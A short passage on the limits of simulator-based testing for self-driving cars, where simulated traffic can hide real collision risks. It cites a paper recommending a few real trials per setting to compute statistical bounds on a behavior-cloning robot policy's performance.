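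The result also holds only for the traffic that the simulator generates. If simulated drivers always brake for the car, for instance, the test will miss the collisions that inattentive drivers cause. Real-world tests help, but each new setting needs its own tests. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy* argues that people are often poor at guessing which unfamiliar settings will harm a robot's performance, and recommends using a few real trials in each setting to compute statistical bounds on that performance.
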